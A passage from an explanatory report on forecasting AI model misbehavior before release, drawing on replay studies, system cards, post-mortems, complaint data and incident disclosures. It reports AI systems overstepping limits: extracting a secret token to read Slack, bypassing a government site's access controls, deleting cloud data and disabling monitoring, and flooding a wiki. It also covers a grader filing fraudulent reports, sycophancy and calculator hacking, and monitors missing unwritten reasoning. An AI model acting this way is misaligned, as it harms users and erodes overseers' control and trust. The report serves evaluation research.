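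The study sampled conversations from the whole period in which the previous model was in use. Williams and colleagues now think that the last few weeks would have been a better choice. Even recent conversations can't account for changes caused by the release itself, for example if a more capable model attracts new kinds of work.

Some of the bias in replay rates is consistent, so it can be corrected. Replaying GPT‑5.1 on its own conversations gave 34.2 cases of harassment per 100,000, compared with a real rate of 70.4. The same check for GPT‑5.2 gave 37.6, compared with 56.0. A developer could forecast a new model's rate by multiplying the old model's production rate by the ratio of the new model's replay rate to the old model's replay rate. For example, hateful content rose from 14.3 per 100,000 in GPT‑5.2's replay to 25.1 in GPT‑5.4's, a factor of 1.76. Multiplying GPT‑5.2's production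 rate of 17.8 by 1.76 gives 31, which is closer to the actual 39 than either the replay forecast of 25 or the no-change forecast of 18.

For GPT‑5.4, this correction gives a median error of about 1.25 across all nine content categories for which Williams and colleagues published the necessary rates, compared with about 1.5 for the uncorrected replay and about 1.4 for the no-change forecast. This calculation was made after the fact on nine categories, so the correction needs testing on a new release.

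### Finding new kinds of misbehavior

The audit in step 3 is meant to find failures that nobody has thought of, since counting known behaviors doesn't help with those. Calculator hacking was the only significant new form of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period. It first appeared in GPT‑5.1, and they found that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. For GPT‑5.4, an audit of production conversations found nothing new, so there was nothing new for the replay to miss.

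This is limited evidence that the audit works. The researchers already knew about calculator hacking when they ran the audit on GPT‑5.1, and OpenAI reports that calculator hacking had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior in the study. A rarer or subtler failure would be a harder test.

### Replaying work that uses tools

Chats are fairly simple to replay, but coding agents' work is harder because an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, such as reading files, running programs and sending requests over a network. The files may have changed since the original task, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer is trying to predict.

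Williams and colleagues dealt with this by having another language model write the tools' responses. They tried it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The model writing the responses had access to what happened in the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only connections to network services.

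Researchers measured realism by showing GPT‑5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asking which was real. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with it, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

Convincing transcripts can still give an inaccurate rate of misbehavior, so the researchers also replayed GPT‑5.4's own coding tasks with GPT‑5.4. OpenAI reports that the rates of misaligned behavior in the replays roughly matched the real rates, within the margins of error.

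### Forecasts in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI first published replay forecasts in March 2026, as a pilot in the GPT‑5.4 card. It estimated that about 47 of every 100,000 replies from the model would violate its harassment policy (99.9534% compliance). OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower, but Williams and colleagues later measured 63 per 100,000. OpenAI used the forecasts mainly to check for large regressions, which they could still detect with an error of this size.

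In its April card for GPT‑5.5, OpenAI called the method "still experimental" and acknowledged that some estimates had significant biases. It suspected, for example, that removing personal details from conversations had led the grader to flag fabricated facts where there were none. The card also included OpenAI's first replay of internal coding tasks. GPT‑5.5 misbehaved slightly more than GPT‑5.4 in several categories, but nearly all of the misbehavior was minor. The rate of serious misbehavior was 0.01% for both models.

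In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI began reporting forecasts that compare replays of the new model with replays of the old one. It had previously compared replays of the new model with the old model's production rate. OpenAI predicted that GPT‑5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT‑5.5, with 40% more sexual content (up from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies) and roughly 40% fewer poor responses about mental health. It treated a change as significant if the p-value was below 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories will appear to have changed.

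OpenAI also replayed GPT‑5.5 on its own conversations and compared the results with production. For disallowed content, the median error was 1.2, and most errors were consistent with chance. For deception and other misaligned behavior, the median error was 1.5, and several errors were too large to be chance. These figures measure only the accuracy of the replay software, not the effect of changed conversations, so they don't show how accurate the GPT‑5.6 forecasts would be.

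OpenAI stated in the GPT‑5.6 card that it couldn't fairly check its April forecasts for GPT‑5.5 against what happened, because it had changed the replay pipeline so much that the old estimates and the new production rates were not comparable. It had forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT‑5.5, and it now forecast 8.6 for GPT‑5.6 Sol. Yet when it replayed both models with the new pipeline, it found no significant difference in harassment between them. Most of the apparent sixfold improvement must therefore come from the change in measurement.

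OpenAI had good reasons to improve its pipeline, but afterward nobody could tell whether the April forecasts had been right. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the old graders and running them once more after release, alongside the new ones. OpenAI said it would make such checks a priority for future cards.

For internal coding work, OpenAI did compare a forecast for GPT‑5.6 Sol with real use. The replay predicted that Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling monitoring, more often than GPT‑5.5. When OpenAI staff began using Sol, monitoring showed an increase of similar size. The forecast was useful because it correctly warned of worse behavior, but OpenAI didn't publish the size of either increase. Some of the replayed tasks also came from staff already using a near-final version of Sol, so the forecast wasn't based purely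 on the old model's traffic.

In September, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Sol and GPT‑6 Astra. Its monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 73 tasks for Sol (0.135%) and 34 for Astra (0.063%), a drop of 53% (95% range about 30% to 69%, treating the two counts as independent). Minor flags also fell, from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%, but flags for credential searches became more common. In one serious case, a user asked Astra only to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

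Astra mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning more often than Sol did, but in tasks where neither model mentioned it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The monitor's partial reliance on the model's written reasoning is a harder problem, because OpenAI found elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to misbehavior that the monitor missed.

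The forecast also applies only to the kind of work that was replayed. OpenAI's result and AISI's finding that Astra was worse than Sol can both be correct, because OpenAI's employees mostly asked for ordinary engineering help, while AISI simulated hard cybersecurity tests.

The rates of serious misbehavior can't be compared across cards. Sol's 0.135% is more than ten times the 0.01% OpenAI reported for GPT‑5.5, but OpenAI had since changed its severity scale and increased the number of misalignment categories from 6 to 11. The forecasting section of the Astra card covers only internal coding work. There, OpenAI doesn't forecast rates for ChatGPT or compare its July forecasts for GPT‑5.6 in ChatGPT with the outcomes.

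### What outsiders can do with public conversations

People outside an AI company can't replay its private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of 1 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The conversations come from people who agreed to have their chats published in exchange for free access to GPT‑3.5 and GPT‑4.

To test WildChat as a substitute, Williams and colleagues had GPT‑5.1, GPT‑5.2 and GPT‑5.4 each write a new final reply in each of 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the results with the models' behavior in production. Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat estimates were right about which of two models would misbehave more in about 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

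Replaying real conversations can also reveal failures that didn't exist when the conversations took place. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that GPT‑5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often on WildChat as it had in real use. But individual forecasts can be far off. Across five OpenAI models, 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. If an outsider estimates 10 per 100,000, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 1 or as high as 100.

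WildChat works worst for behaviors involving tools and long tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for six agent-related behaviors, such as lying about tools, than for the rest, and conclude that WildChat is a much weaker guide to what agents will do. They must have calculated the 37-fold figure differently from their average error of 3.6 for all eight misaligned behaviors, since six of the eight are in the agent group.

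Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error rose only from 3.6 to 4.0 for misaligned behaviors, but it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty. A grader that sees only a confident answer has little evidence that the model had doubts.

Replaying real conversations may be most useful to outsiders for comparing companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT‑5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for testing models in invented scenarios, the two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may measure general quality, such as how often a model makes things up, rather than its tendency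 toward rarer and more serious misconduct. They also warn that an OpenAI grader may favor OpenAI's models.

Williams and colleagues could check their forecasts against OpenAI's private production rates, but outsiders can't do this for other companies' models. WildChat came from people using OpenAI's models, so it may predict the behavior of Claude or Gemini less well, and only Anthropic and Google have the data to find out. An outsider also needs early access to a model to forecast its behavior before release.

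## What do complaints and incident reports reveal that the gate missed?

Complaints have revealed behavior that a developer had no test for, and faults in parts of a product that the tests did not cover. Complaint counts are a poor measure of how common a failure is, because they also depend on how many people notice and report it.

### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

OpenAI later explained that the GPT‑4o update it withdrew for flattering users had gone through four kinds of review. Staff ran offline tests of math, coding, personality and general usefulness. Experienced model designers chatted with the model to judge how it felt in use. Safety tests, which could block the release, mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. A small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, and OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired replies and patterns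 of use.

The offline tests generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the model. Some of the designers said its behavior felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet turned them into release tests. It relied on the good test results and released the model despite a few testers' unease.

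The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so the first users to complain had noticed the problem without being told that the model had changed.

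OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together made the model more sycophantic. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that ratings can favor agreeable replies. This may also explain the good A/B test results, since training had rewarded the model for winning users' approval and the test largely measured approval. A larger A/B test with the same measurements would probably have produced the same wrong result with a smaller margin of error.

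OpenAI had no gate set for sycophancy, so the failure came from a missing test rather than an overfitted one. Finding overfitting would have required a sycophancy test that the model passed and fresh sycophancy prompts that it failed. Without the gate set, neither G nor F − G could be calculated. New math problems or new malicious requests would probably have given results as reassuring as the old ones.

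OpenAI said it was adding the missing sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to let behavior problems block a launch even when A/B results looked good, and planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models early and give direct feedback. The sycophancy scores it later published for GPT‑5 came from this change of approach.

### Anthropic's two post-mortems

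Anthropic has published two post-mortems on periods when users complained of worse replies and its own tests did not at first show why. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) covers August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) covers March and April 2026. Both are mainly about the quality of Claude's work, especially in coding, rather than flattery or deception. But a change to the servers or the system prompt could also alter how much a model flatters or deceives, and a test of the model alone would miss that too.

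| Fault | Introduced | Fixed | Days | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Aug 5, 2025 | Sept 4 | 30 | Worse replies from Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Misconfigured servers | Aug 25, 2025 | Sept 2 | 8 | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies; syntax errors in code |
| Error in choosing the next word | Aug 25, 2025 | Sept 4 to 12, depending on the model | 10 to 18 | The likeliest word sometimes dropped from consideration |
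| Lower default reasoning effort | Mar 4, 2026 | Apr 7 | 34 | Less intelligent replies |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | Mar 26, 2026 | Apr 10 | 15 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| Instruction to write briefly | Apr 16, 2026 | Apr 20 | 4 | Worse code |

The first fault initially affected only about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong server. This share was much larger than the initial share of requests partly because each user sends many requests. Even if the fault had stayed at 0.8% and struck at random, someone sending 45 requests would have had a 30% chance of encountering it at least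 once. Users who encountered the fault were also likely to encounter it again, because their follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

A release test would have had little chance of detecting a fault at that initial rate. Even if every misrouted reply had failed, the overall failure rate would have risen by at most 0.8 points, which is less than the margin of error of about 1.9 points on a 500-prompt test with a failure rate near 5%. The real effect was smaller because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The test also could have detected the fault only if its prompts went through the same faulty routing as users' requests.

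Complaints did not lead Anthropic straight to the cause either. By late August, developers were posting examples of poor output on Reddit, X and YouTube. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports speculation that Anthropic was deliberately limiting the model or had secretly changed it. The three faults had different symptoms on different systems, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. When negative reports jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. *Model output quality* (2025), posted on Anthropic's status page, credits detailed community reports with helping the company isolate the bugs.

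Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the systems that serve customers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who thought Anthropic had missed a simpler remedy. He was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which check that a small piece of code gives the right output. For the error in choosing the next word, unit tests might well be more sensitive than tests of the model's replies.

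The three faults in the 2026 episode reached users in quite different ways. In one case, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had correctly shown slightly lower intelligence and much less delay, and it judged the trade worthwhile. Users disagreed, so the mistake was in that decision.

The second fault was a bug that appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so a test made of short, uninterrupted tasks would never have triggered it. Once triggered, the bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning, and Claude continued working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its actions. The change that introduced the bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments also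 made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and finding the cause took more than a week.

In the third case, Anthropic told Claude Code to keep its final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Release testing had again lacked a necessary test, but this time the test was available and Anthropic hadn't run it on the change.

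Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback. It said it was ultimately able to find and fix the problems because people used the program's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. None of the faults affected direct access through the company's programming interface, so an outsider testing the models that way would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code users were getting worse results. In the earlier notation, these faults fall under D − R, the difference between a replay and the live product.

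### Why complaints do not give a failure rate

If every complaint is about a real failure, the number of complaints is:

complaints per million replies = failures per million replies × share of failures that users report

Suppose that 100 of every million replies fail and users report 4% of the failures. The developer receives 4 complaints per million replies. It then releases an update that halves the failures to 50 per million. But news stories about the problem have taught users to recognize it, and they now report 12% of failures. Complaints rise to 6 per million. Judging by complaints alone, the developer would conclude that the problem had become 50% more common.

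Some complaints are also about acceptable replies. If users object to 1 in 100,000 of these, they add about 10 complaints per million replies, more than the number about real failures in either period. Total complaints would then rise from about 14 to 16 per million between the two periods, and most would be unrelated to the failure the developer was trying to track.

In principle, a developer could measure the share of failures that get reported and use it to correct the complaint count. It could grade a random million replies from the new version and check which failures had led to a complaint. In the example, it would expect to find 50 failures, 6 of them reported. With so few cases, the 95% range for the reported share would be about 6% to 24%, so 6 complaints per million could correspond to anything from about 25 to 107 failures. The graded sample alone would give a much narrower range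 for the failure rate, about 38 to 66 per million, so the complaint count would add almost nothing to the estimate.

Comparing two versions in an A/B test solves part of the problem, because both groups of users see the same news on the same days, so publicity should affect their reporting about equally. The comparison can still mislead if the new version's failures are harder to notice. For example, users will probably complain less about plausible invented citations than about absurd ones.

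Thumbs-down ratings are more common than written complaints, but they can also miss problems. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The absence of one is much weaker evidence that nothing did. This is especially true of sycophancy, because people who enjoy being agreed with may give the reply a thumbs-up, so ratings could improve as the model becomes more sycophantic.

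Other harms go unreported because the user can't see them or because someone else suffers them. People who ask a factual question often can't tell that the answer is wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a ChatGPT conversation in which the model repeatedly helped a user who wanted to make a girl cry, and the girl had no way to rate the responses.

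Publicity can raise or lower the number of complaints. Fortune (2026) reported in April that several heavy users of Claude Code had canceled their subscriptions, and that others felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints. Coverage like this encourages more people to report problems. But users who cancel stop sending feedback, so a product could lose its most dissatisfied users and receive fewer complaints without having improved.

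### Turning complaints into tests

Complaints are more useful as a source of test cases. A developer can collect conversations in which users pointed out an error, have the old and new models each answer them, and grade both sets of replies the same way. The result then doesn't depend on how many people complained.

OpenAI compared GPT‑5.5 with GPT‑5.4 on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. GPT‑5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. The second improvement is much smaller because GPT‑5.5 tends to make more claims in each response, and each additional claim could be wrong.

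An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the old model makes 12 claims per response and 5% of its claims are wrong. If errors are independent, about 46% of its responses contain at least one wrong claim. The new model's error rate per claim is 23% lower, at 3.85%, but it makes 15 claims per response, so about 44.5% of its responses contain an error, which is only about 3% fewer than before. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so the real numbers may be quite different.

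Both measures are valid because people use responses differently. Someone checking a response line by line cares about the accuracy of each claim, while someone who acts on the whole response may be harmed by a single error. A gate that measured only the accuracy of individual claims would show a large improvement that people who act on whole responses would hardly notice.

Tests built from complaints have the same selection problem as any set of challenging prompts, and they contain only errors that users could spot. A developer could keep a fresh sample by withholding a random half of each month's complaints from the people who train the model. If their fixes generalize, the new version should improve about as much on the withheld half as on the half they used.

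### Searching for conversations that went badly

Most users who are unhappy with a conversation never file a complaint, but their messages may still show it. At OpenAI, Sheahan had AI models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, then look for anything the assistant had done to cause it. The search covered only users whose settings allowed this use of their data. Conversations where the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

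The search found problems that few developers would have thought to test for. One user waited for hours because the assistant kept promising to finish work in the background, which it could not do. Another user asked ambiguously for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data. The assistant did not ask what the user meant or suggest a backup. It wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the user lost all their data. The mistake became clear when the user came back to complain, but a grader looking only at the assistant's reply might have passed the code.

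Sheahan also checked whether the method could rediscover known differences between models. From the conversations alone, the AI judges found that GPT‑5 had a less colloquial tone than GPT‑4o and made fewer untrue statements, which matched users' social media posts and OpenAI's release notes. On a separate set of conversations labeled by human experts, newer judge models found more of the real problems and raised fewer false alarms than older ones.

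A doubled rate of violations helps reviewers decide where to look, but they will miss most violations if they look only there. Suppose the mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and 2% of these contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Reviewers would have to read about 50 of the conversations where the mood worsens to find one violation. Reading all of them would uncover only about 10% of violations, because the other 95% of conversations contain many more. Searching for worsening moods is also likely to miss flattery that users enjoy, which was much of what went wrong with GPT‑4o.

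### What incident counts can supply

After the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, OpenAI set up a public page for cases in which its models had taken unauthorized actions. The page listed 19 cases by October 16, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). These cases show what can go wrong. In one, a model on a research task got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The task's automated grader did not consistently treat this as a problem and marked some of the responses correct. In a case from October 6, an automated grader itself tried to submit fraudulent reports about its findings. A developer that relies on AI graders for its release tests has good reason to study both cases.

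The incident page's count of 19 cases is much less informative. The page doesn't give the total number of tasks, including those without misbehavior, so the count can't be turned into a rate like the one from OpenAI's replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Many of the cases also happened during training or testing, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter the same behavior.

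Comparing versions by their incident counts is especially risky because incidents can take months to surface. Most of the 19 cases took place in May or June, and months passed before OpenAI found them or made them public. The four it added in mid-October all dated from June, and it learned of three of them only in August or September. An older model will tend to have more known incidents than a new one simply because investigators have had longer to find them. OpenAI has also extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which should reveal more incidents even if the models behave no worse, just as the invented complaints increased while failures fell.

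OpenAI decides which cases to publish. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the procedure it introduced in September. Any employee can flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, typically those that involve other organizations, take longer. An employee who wants a case disclosed but is overruled can appeal to senior leaders. The company says it is acting voluntarily because the industry has no common disclosure standard. A developer with a longer list of incidents may therefore just be more open than its competitors.

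At least one case became public only because outsiders found it. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

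Some laws require developers to report incidents, but mainly severe ones. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Its definition mainly covers catastrophic harm, injuries or deaths from a loss of control or stolen model weights, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers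 72 hours.

These duties can give regulators early warning of a dangerous failure and a record of how the developer responded. They can't show how often models in use flatter people, give poor advice or invent facts, because most such failures never reach the legal threshold for reporting. An update like GPT‑4o's could affect hundreds of millions of people for several days without producing a reportable incident. Outsiders will also learn little from individual reports in California, where the law exempts them from public records requests and instead provides for an annual summary of anonymized, combined data.

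## Does the gap grow when successive versions face the same gate?

The gap can grow, although retests of older benchmarks found much less overfitting than theory allows. Image-recognition test sets still ranked models correctly after almost a decade of heavy reuse. Behavioral gates are at greater risk of overfitting because some appear to have only about 50 prompts per category, and because staff read the failing replies and train the model to avoid them.

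### Training on failures and picking winners

Suppose a version fails on 10 of 200 gate prompts (5%) and would also fail on 5% of fresh ones. Staff write training examples that resemble the 10 failures. If the next version learns only those cases, it passes all 200 gate prompts and still fails on 5% of fresh ones, so the gap, F − G, grows from 0 to 5 points in one release. With a harder gate set, staff might repair only a few failures per release, and the gap would widen more gradually. The gap cannot exceed F, because G cannot fall below zero.

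*PsychoSafe* (2026) shows how narrow the effect of training can be. Its researchers fine-tuned a model to refuse unsafe requests in a psychologically informed way. They disclosed that their training data contained 37 of the 440 prompts in SORRY-Bench, a public refusal test. The original model refused 59% of 200 unsafe prompts from another test, XSTest, that are worded like harmless ones. The fine-tuned model refused only 17%. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuned model treated such prompts as outside the scope of its training. A developer who tested only prompts like the training examples would have missed this decline.

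A developer can also overfit by choosing among candidates, even without training on any failure. Suppose ten candidates each have a true pass rate of 95%, and the developer tests each on 200 prompts and releases the one with the best score. Each score has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05/200), or 1.54 percentage points. If the scores are independent, the best of the ten is on average 2.2 points too high, so the released candidate appears to fail on less than 3% of prompts when its true failure rate is 5%. If the gate requires a 97% pass rate, a single candidate has a 12% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 73%.

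The gap can grow when each version starts from the previous winner. Part of a winner's luck is random variation in its replies, which disappears on the next run. But the winner may also be unusually good at these particular 200 prompts, and its successor can inherit that. If every release is instead the best of ten unrelated candidates, the gap stays at about 2 points. Trying more candidates increases it slowly, and the best of 100 would score about 3.4 points too high.

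In practice, candidates are rarely independent. Versions from one developer tend to fail on the same prompts, so their scores differ less and luck adds less to the winner's score.

### What a reusable test set can guarantee

Adaptive reuse means deciding what to try next after seeing earlier results on the same test set. Ordinary margins of error assume that the model was fixed before anyone saw a result. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how badly those margins can fail when it wasn't. In one simulation, they created 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples reserved for testing. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. They kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest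 into a classifier. Because the tiny chance correlations of those 500 attributes added up, the classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, but it scored only about 50% on fresh data.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, lets an analyst use the training set freely but consult the holdout set only through a program. For each question, such as how often a new version fails, the program compares the answers from the two sets. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Otherwise, it returns the training-set answer, so the analyst learns only that the sets agree. The program stops answering when the budget runs out.

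Until then, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen distance of the truth, however the analyst picked the questions. The analyst can ask an enormous number of questions if few of them reveal overfitting. But for 100 questions, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, the guarantee requires about 55 million holdout examples under the published formula. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the settings in their proof for direct use. With looser settings, Thresholdout prevented overfitting in their simulation with 10,000 holdout examples.

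Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler method for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. An entrant can inflate an ordinary leaderboard score without learning anything about the task by submitting sets of random guesses, keeping the sets that are more than half correct, and then submitting their majority vote. After k submissions scored on n hidden labels, this can inflate the final score by an amount that grows as √(k/n).

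The Ladder shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. For k submissions scored on n labels, its error is at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the entrant uses. With 4,000 labels, going from 10 to 1,000 submissions multiplies √(k/n) by 10 but the Ladder's error bound by only about 1.13. The bound covers only the best score so far. A version that does not clear the margin gets no score of its own, so a developer could not use the Ladder to measure a regression.

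In the practical version of the Ladder, the margin is one standard error of the difference between paired results. Suppose a new version passes 7 gate prompts that the previous best version failed, and fails 3 that it passed. On 200 prompts, this is an improvement of 2 points with a standard error of about 1.6, so the Ladder would report the new score. If the counts were 6 and 4, the improvement would be 1 point and the Ladder would repeat the old score. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting on small test sets, which is a concern for a gate of this size.

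Staff learn even less if the gate reports only whether a version passed. If they stop at the first pass, ten attempts can raise the chance of releasing a bad version at most tenfold. With a 99% pass mark on 200 prompts, a version with a true pass rate of 95% has a 0.23% chance of passing, so the chance that any of ten such versions passes is at most 2.3%. Dwork and colleagues argue more generally that short answers reveal little about a test set, so they leave few ways to adapt to it.

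All these guarantees depend on staff not seeing the test cases and their results. They do not apply if staff read the failing replies and write training examples from them, which is the usual way to repair a model's behavior.

### Retests of older benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could and collected 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but the rankings barely changed. The best ImageNet model dropped to third and the fourth-best rose to first, though both scored 72.2% on the new images.

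The newer, more accurate models lost less than the older ones. Each point of improvement on the old test set came with an improvement of about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images. If years of reuse had caused the drop, newer models should have lost the most, because researchers had had more opportunity to tune them to the old images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder, but they could not rule out overfitting that lowered every model's score by the same amount.

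The comparison looks different in error rates. The best CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while a much weaker classifier's less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. Recht and colleagues describe a statistical model that can reconcile the two comparisons. Each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer follows a normal curve. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount, every classifier's accuracy falls by the same amount on a probit scale, which converts percentages into standard deviations on that curve. Both classifiers fall by about 0.45 on this scale, as they would if the images were harder and overfitting had not grown.

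Small choices in building a test set can have large effects on measured accuracy. Recht and colleagues asked online workers whether each image matched its label, then built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool. Accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set when workers had accepted the new set's images 73% of the time on average, but 2.1 points higher when they had accepted them 93% of the time.

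*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces most of the ImageNet drop to the attempt to match the old images' difficulty. Recht and colleagues picked new images with acceptance rates like those of the old ones, but they estimated each rate from only about ten workers. The pool of new images was worse on average, so a new image's high rate was more likely to be due to chance than an old image's. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping fair and rigged coins ten times each. About 1 in 1,000 fair coins will land heads every time, just as a coin rigged to always land heads would.

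With 40 workers per image, the acceptance rate was 80.7% for the new images and 85.2% for the old. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Staff who write fresh gate prompts can make a similar mistake if they match a hard gate set by keeping new prompts that an old model failed on a single try. The model will have failed some easy prompts by chance, so the fresh set will be too easy and could hide overfitting.

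Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, avoids the problem by randomly splitting each test set in two. Entrants see their scores on the public part during the competition, and the private part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores across 120 competitions, one with over 35,000 submissions. Even among top entries, the difference that overfitting might explain was typically less than 1 point. The study did not analyze rankings, because entries with nearly equal scores can swap places by chance. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review, also found that public and private scores generally rose and fell together.

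This is reassuring about reuse in general, but less so for gates with few examples. The competitions with large differences had flawed splits or very little data, such as a public test set of 90 examples or a private one of 100. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, found clearer overfitting in language models. They hired people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems modeled on GSM8k, a popular test of school mathematics. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 of the new problems and 4.1 of the old, so the new ones were not harder. But some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse, while the leading models of the time showed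 little or no drop. The rankings therefore partly changed, since a Phi or Mistral model could fall behind a rival with the same GSM8k score.

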